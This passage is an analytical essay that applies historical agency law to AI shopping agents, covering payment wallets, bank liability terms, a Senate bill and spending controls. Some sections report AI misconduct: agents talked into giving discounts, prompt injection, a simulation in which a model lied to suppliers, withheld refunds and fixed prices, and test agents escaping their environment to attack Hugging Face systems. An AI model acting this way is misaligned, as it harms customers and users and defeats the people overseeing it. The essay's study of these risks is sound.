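*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives an example of that danger. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl expect more companies to try to limit their liability this way if courts and legislators treat software as an independent agent.

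They therefore use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and would keep the companies behind AI agents responsible for what the agents do. They would restrict what the software can access rather than rely on rewards and penalties. For example, an agent placing phone calls through an online service usually needs an account that the service can trace to a person.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also starts from agency law and the economics of principals and agents, but is less confident that the usual remedies will work. A user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping website without saying which risks it may take or when it must ask. The agent may act too quickly for anyone to watch and may make decisions that nobody can explain. Kolt proposes labelling AI agents so they can be identified, monitoring them continuously and keeping records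 of what they do. He would also make the people and companies responsible for unsafe agents pay for the harm, to compensate victims and encourage more care. He notes that several companies may share responsibility for one agent, which makes it harder to decide whom to sue. In the heater case, the visitor might have to choose between the firm, the agent's developer and the supplier of the underlying model.

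These proposals also raise doubts about using a fund to influence the agent itself. Unlike many Roman slaves, an AI agent is not saving to buy its freedom. Heine and Quintavalla think legal incentives would not affect an AI but could still influence its makers. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AIs with property would have something to lose, so the law could deter them. But Kolt mentions the reply that programming an agent to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to control. An agent that sells heaters and is programmed to protect its fund might hide a faulty sale from the firm. It seems safer to design the fund so that the deployer bears the loss.

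Agency law also covers a harm that no fund would compensate. In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user tells an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent pays $350, although another seller offers the same model for $300, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The agent has kept to its limit and paid the seller, so nobody has a claim on a fund, but the user has lost $50. Under agency law, an agent owes its principal loyalty, and Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents to meet the same standard. They point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models in early 2025 ranked the instructions of the company deploying a model above those of the user. An agent that followed such rules would legally be working for the company, even while spending the user's money.

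## Which of the old controls work for AI agents that spend money

In late 2026, AI agents pay with a user's card, a prepaid balance or a bank login, and the terms of these payment methods largely determine how much the user can lose. Some of the old controls work well for these agents, especially limits that sellers and payment companies can read and enforce. Controls that relied on what a slave, steward or merchant agent wanted or feared mostly fail for AI agents, unless they act on the company that provides the agent.

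### How AI agents pay

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, so far only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the steps. The user adds a card once. When the agent has found something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. Instead of the real card number, the agent gets a token from the card network. This is a stand-in number that has a separate expiry date and security code, and the charge goes to the real card. The card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet for agents to require a security check for every purchase.

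Having the user approve each purchase is close to a Roman master's order for a single purchase. The user sees the item and the price, so he can catch a coat in the wrong size. He can't see which cheaper coats the agent passed over, and someone who approves forty purchases a week may soon stop reading the requests.

OpenAI expects users to eventually approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods, instead of being asked every time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described similar plans in June, under which Visa would handle fraud detection and refunds.

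Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses payment mandates, which are records that the user signs cryptographically. A user who is present can sign for a particular basket of goods, and one who will be away can sign conditions beforehand, such as a maximum price and a deadline. A seller or payment company can then verify that the user approved the record and that nobody has altered it.

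Other services let the user set aside money for the agent to spend. One is PayBox, which the payments company MoonPay launched in July (Fortune, 2026). The user deposits money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency, and a Claude or ChatGPT agent can spend it with any merchant that accepts agents.

### What the banks' terms do

Banks have been much less welcoming. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or transact, although customers can share read-only data with some providers. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block outside agents. PYMNTS counted four large banks with such restrictions by October 19 (*Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

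Customers can still give agents their passwords, and in November several banks changed their terms in response. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts. At Citi, this includes what hackers do if they break into the agent or if it leaks the customer's login. The banks say they won't reverse a transaction that an automated assistant started, even by mistake. Customers who use Citi's own agents take on no such extra liability. A Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), says that Citi treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, and that Wells Fargo's new terms were due to take effect on November 24. The banks advise customers to stop giving agents financial details, according to *Major US banks crack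 down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026).

Under the reported rule on hacking, Citi would leave the customer with the loss after a hacker takes over the agent. This is harsher than the Roman rule for the nearest case. A slave's general power to dispose of his fund ended when someone stole him, so the thief could not use that power to sell the master's mule.

The banks have a reasonable argument, since the customer chose the agent and the bank cannot inspect its security. But most customers can't inspect it either, and a bank is better placed to notice an unusual transfer. The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu reports that lenders have told regulators agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were looking at whether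 the banks' liability terms are unfair.

### The bill in the Senate

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 21, 2026, would have the opposite effect. It would let people appoint an AI agent to shop and manage accounts for them on large online platforms. Its definition of such an agent includes conditions that would have suited a careful Roman lender: the user must have authorised it in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way.

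Under the bill, platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would keep the register, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agents would have to follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep records. The bill does not settle when an agent's contract binds the user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Those two questions took up most of the praetor's edict on slaves and managers. The bill is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

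*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, defined a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers and included personal finance among the services covered. The largest banks might therefore have had to restore the access they cut off in October. Users could not waive the agent's duties to them, whatever the terms of service said.

### Six controls compared

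| Control | What made it work | Whether AI agents meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | Outsiders could learn the limits. | Partly. A signed mandate can carry limits, but many sellers and banks never see it. |
| Capped fund | The law stopped creditors at the value of the fund. | A prepaid balance limits what the agent can spend, but not what the user may owe. |
| Audit | Somebody could compare records that the agent did not control. | Partly. Several companies keep detailed records, but these do not link up. |
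| Reward and punishment | The agent wanted or feared something. | Not reliably. Penalties have to fall on the provider. |
| Reputation | People could recognise a cheat and refuse to deal with him. | For providers, yes. For individual agents, mostly no. |
| Revocation | The news reached the agent and those who dealt with him. | Yes, if the user notices the trouble and every system checks. |

### Limits that a seller can read

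A Roman owner could hold customers to a limit if he had posted it where they could read it. Those who deal with an AI agent often can't see its limits. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has one of the instruction, and the payment service has one of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

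The order goes through because of how websites grant access. Many use a standard called OAuth, under which the user approves an application once and the application then presents an access token to show it has permission. If the user approved purchases weeks ago, the token still works for them today, even though the user has now told the agent only to search. This is like a master telling only his slave to stop buying, while leaving up the notice outside the shop that says the slave may buy.

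Luitel proposes sending the limits along with the order. The provider would turn the user's request into terms that other systems can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching, no purchase and no passing of purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these terms first, because the provider could get the translation wrong. The provider would also sign a record that links the account, the agent and the task. Each system would check the record before acting, so the retailer would refuse the order for the shirt.

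Banks usually know less about a purchase than the retailer does. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports a discussion of this gap at a banking conference in November. A bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, so it would have no reason to stop a $28 payment to a clothes shop.

Outsiders can also try to talk an agent out of limits that exist only in its instructions. In Project Vend, a 2025 trial by Anthropic, the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people from the firm Andon Labs did the physical work. Staff persuaded the model to hand out discount codes and give some things away. It offered employees 25 per cent off, although nearly all its customers were employees, and sold metal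 cubes for less than it had paid for them. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

That model is several generations old, so the loss is poor evidence of how well a current agent would keep a shop. But the same kind of pressure can come from a web page. Davis Wright Tremaine warns of prompt injection, in which a seller or a criminal shows the agent text that it mistakes for the user's instructions. A spending limit is safer in the payment system, because persuading the agent to overspend doesn't change the limit there.

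### A purse is not quite a peculium

PayBox looks like the slave's fund, and it limits some losses very well. Suppose a hacker takes over an agent. If the agent has a purse of $200, the user can lose up to $200. If it can freely charge a card with an $8,000 limit, the user can lose up to $8,000, less whatever he wins back in disputes. If it has the login to a bank account with $20,000 in it, the user can lose all of it, and under Citi's reported terms he would have no claim on the bank.

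But the purse limits what the agent can pay at once, while the peculium limited what creditors could claim later. Suppose an agent with a $200 purse signs the user up for a year's subscription at $60 a month. The purse covers three payments. The seller may still claim the other $540 from the user, and could not have known from the purse that the user meant to risk only $200.

A seller who is owed money can't claim it from the agent. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports an analysis by the firm Gamma Law that under American law an AI system can't own property or owe a debt. The same was true of a Roman slave, but his creditors could use the action on the peculium to sue his master for up to the value of the peculium. Users can give an AI agent a purse, but sellers have no equivalent capped claim. This hardly matters for small purchases paid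 in full, but it matters a good deal for subscriptions, deposits and anything bought on credit. A purse that refills automatically from a bank account also barely limits what the agent can spend.

### Records and who checks them

The auditors at Morden could check the reeve's figures against other people's records. An AI agent can leave far better records than any reeve. Warner's draft would require the agent to record its actions in real time and show the record to the user on request.

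But the agent's provider would keep that log, much as the reeve supplied the figures for his own account. Luitel points out that S. 5051 does not expressly require records that link the user's request to the retailer's order and the payment. The retailer may recognise the provider without knowing which agent placed the order, and the payment service may label the same customer differently. An auditor would first have to work out whether the entries from the provider, the retailer and the payment service concern the same purchase.

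A signed mandate, like a tally, makes alterations visible. It also shares the tally's main limitation, which is that it can't show what should have happened. Wagman (2026) notes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that a signature proves what the user authorised but can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in his interest.

Users may not be able to tell from the results how well an agent bargained for them. In Project Deal, another Anthropic trial, Claude agents haggled with one another to buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. They closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model. These employees got worse prices on average but rated their deals about as fair as the others did. This is a mild form of Arrow's hidden information, because the employees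 could read every message and still not know that a better agent would have got them a better price.

A second agent can check the first without tiring, but it may share the first one's weaknesses. In the second phase of Project Vend, later in 2025, Anthropic put an AI chief executive in charge of its AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits went up. Both agents ran on the same model, so the executive shared the shopkeeper's tendency to please people. Requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before it promised anything seems to have helped more.

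The *Seneschaucy* also combined officials who checked one another with written warrants for sales.

### Agents with nothing to lose

Some of the old controls relied on what the agent wanted, such as half the profit for Giovanni Lissado and freedom for Cronion. An AI agent has no savings or family for a court to reach, and Gamma Law notes that no court can order software to pay damages. A user also can't assume that threatening to switch an AI agent off would work the way the threat of dismissal worked on a factor.

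Developers can train an agent to pursue a goal, and users can give it one, but neither is the same as paying it. The agent may also pursue the goal in ways that harm other people. Andon Labs tests for this in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles by email and deals with complaints, and is scored on its final bank balance. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, much more than earlier models. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. In some runs it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, lied to suppliers about what rivals were charging, and agreed on prices with competing agents.

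These customers were simulated and the instructions invited ruthlessness, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat real people under ordinary instructions. It does suggest that a strong incentive to make money is a poor substitute for limits.

Penalties make more sense for the provider, which can lose money and retrain the agent. Under Warner's draft, a pattern of violations by a provider's agents would count against the provider, and the FTC could remove the provider from the register. When setting fines, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault that overcharged 10,000 people would count as 10,000 violations. Unlike the factors' £200 bond, this penalty would grow with the harm. PYMNTS reports that an enforcement attorney in New York also wants providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

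Providers may also have interests of their own. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases made through its wallet, according to Wagman, who expects business models to change. If providers start to earn fees from merchants, users could overpay without noticing, like the phonograph buyer. Warner's draft would forbid an agent from acting for its own benefit at the user's expense. The rule's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the audits, because factors who cheated their principals also kept tidy books.

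### Names that are cheap to replace

An AI agent that cheats can return under new credentials, which a Maghribi trader could not easily do. Pogorelec describes a partial remedy, Web Bot Auth, which lets websites verify signed requests from bots. A shop can use it to confirm that a request comes from a known provider's agent, but not to learn how that particular agent has behaved before.

The provider of an AI agent can have a reputation. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a shop that catches one copy cheating learns more about the others than the merchants of Alexandria learned about Abun's relatives. That knowledge may soon be out of date, because the provider can replace the model within weeks with one that behaves better or worse.

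Some sellers already refuse whole classes of agents. Steele reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping assistant, Muse, and that United Airlines restricts agents on its site. This is exclusion on a larger scale than Greif's coalition could have managed, but it affects every user of the product, however well the agent behaved, so it isn't a punishment for cheating. Amazon also has its own reasons for wanting shoppers to visit its site themselves.

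A public register would help if a provider could not register again under a new name. Warner's draft would let providers register by vouching for themselves, with a later review by the FTC or an approved body. Reviewers would have to check who owns each company as well as its name. The draft also treats a person who runs an agent for himself as a provider, so they could have a very large number of providers to check.

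Agents may also weaken reputation as a control on sellers. Microsoft Research built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. In results published in November 2025, the customer agents tended to take the first offer they received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying fast as from having a better product. A merchant with such buyers would do better to answer quickly than to be honest. But the models in that test are old, and a developer could correct this habit fairly easily once somebody had measured it.

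### Agents that hire agents

A user might not know how many other agents an agent has started, just as a Roman master might not know how many sub-slaves his slave owned. Suppose a user lets an agent spend $300 and it divides the work among ten sub-agents. If each inherits the full permission, together they can spend $3,000. The limit holds only if all ten draw on one balance, as each sub-slave's fund was part of the fund held by the slave who owned him.

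Warner's draft would stop an agent from passing its authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" without the user's express and specific consent. Whoever received the authority would have the same duties. This rule seems right for an agent that hires a stranger's agent. It less clearly covers ten copies on the same provider's servers, since no other entity operates them, and a court could read the wording either way.

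*Law at the Speed of AI* includes an agent's copies of itself among the agents the law must deal with. It argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it. Roman law was clearer about responsibility, because it held a ship's operator to deals made by the captain's substitute. A similar rule would make the user or the provider responsible for every sub-agent, so sellers wouldn't have to trace the chain of delegation.

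Agents can also work together without anyone's permission. Davis Wright Tremaine recounts that in July 2026 agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. No money changed hands, but limiting each agent separately would not have limited what they could do together.

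### Cancelling in time

The East India Company needed months to deliver a recall, while a user can cancel a card token in seconds. By the exposure measure, the main remaining risk is the time the user takes to notice a problem. Suppose an agent can spend $50 a minute and goes wrong just after the user falls asleep. If the user wakes eight hours later and needs one minute to cancel, the agent has committed $24,050, only $50 of it during the minute spent cancelling. A daily limit of $200 would have prevented far more of this spending than a faster way to cancel.

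To end an agent's authority, the user also has to cancel every permission that the agent and its sub-agents hold. These may include a card token, a shop login and a mandate that is valid until Friday. Warner's draft would require a simple way to revoke authority and prompt notice to the platform, and it calls on the government's standards institute for ways to make revocation take effect in real time.

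Roman and Hanafi jurists protected people who had not heard that an owner had withdrawn an agent's authority, because the owner could tell them more easily than they could ask. The argument is weaker for a shop whose software could check a mandate's status in a fraction of a second. If a reliable way to check existed, it would be fair for a seller who did not use it to bear the loss.

The rule for bank accounts is still closer to the older one. Under American regulations on electronic transfers, a customer who gives another person access to an account is generally liable for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Regulators wrote this rule with people in mind, and how it applies to software is unsettled, especially when a criminal has taken over the software.

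### The wrong trip

Wagman describes an agent that books a family holiday badly while staying within its $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Card disputes are an uncertain remedy here, and no current rule clearly determines who bears the loss.

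The old rules would have treated the three mistakes differently. Suppose the flights cost $2,400, taxis to the beach will cost $300, and adding the checked bags back to the booking costs $200. The user gave the agent exact dates and asked for "a nice hotel for a beach holiday". The airline could see the spending limit and the checked-bag requirement, but not the dates.

| Mistake | Loss | Closest old rule | Who bears it |
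|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weekend | $2,400 | A private limit does not bind outsiders. An agent who breaks his instructions pays. | The user, who may recover it from whoever answers for the agent |
| Distant hotel | $300 | An owner who gives a vague order bears the result. | The user |
| Missing bags | $200 | A limit that the other party could read binds him. | The airline |

The flights are the hard part. The airline could not have known about the dates, so it keeps the $2,400, just as a lender could claim in full from an owner who had told only his slave not to borrow. Who bears the loss then depends on which historical agent we compare with the software. A Roman master could take the $2,400 out of the slave's fund, but he already owned the fund, so he was no better off. Giovanni Lissado would have had to cover the loss from his own house and land if he had broken his instructions. An English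 auditor would have disallowed the expense, and the reeve would have owed it.

An AI agent has no property from which to pay for a loss. The user loses $2,400 if the agent is treated as his slave, but the provider pays if it is treated as Giovanni was. The historical rules can't settle which of them should pay, because each rule applied where it was already clear whether the agent could be made to pay. Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, as card companies did when they moved some fraud losses onto whichever party had not adopted chip cards. By that test, the provider should pay for the flights, since the user stated the dates and only the provider could make the agent follow them. If the user had written "some weekend in June", he should bear the loss.

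A capped fund would not have changed any of this. A cap only limits how much a principal can lose, and the $2,900 falls within a $5,000 cap.

Posted limits would have helped most. If the mandate had included the dates and the airline's system could read them, the airline would have borne the risk of selling tickets for other dates, like a lender who ignored the notice about Januarius, so it would presumably have refused the booking. Wagman's example instruction, to buy nothing nonrefundable without asking, would also have worked, and the user would have needed to approve only one purchase.
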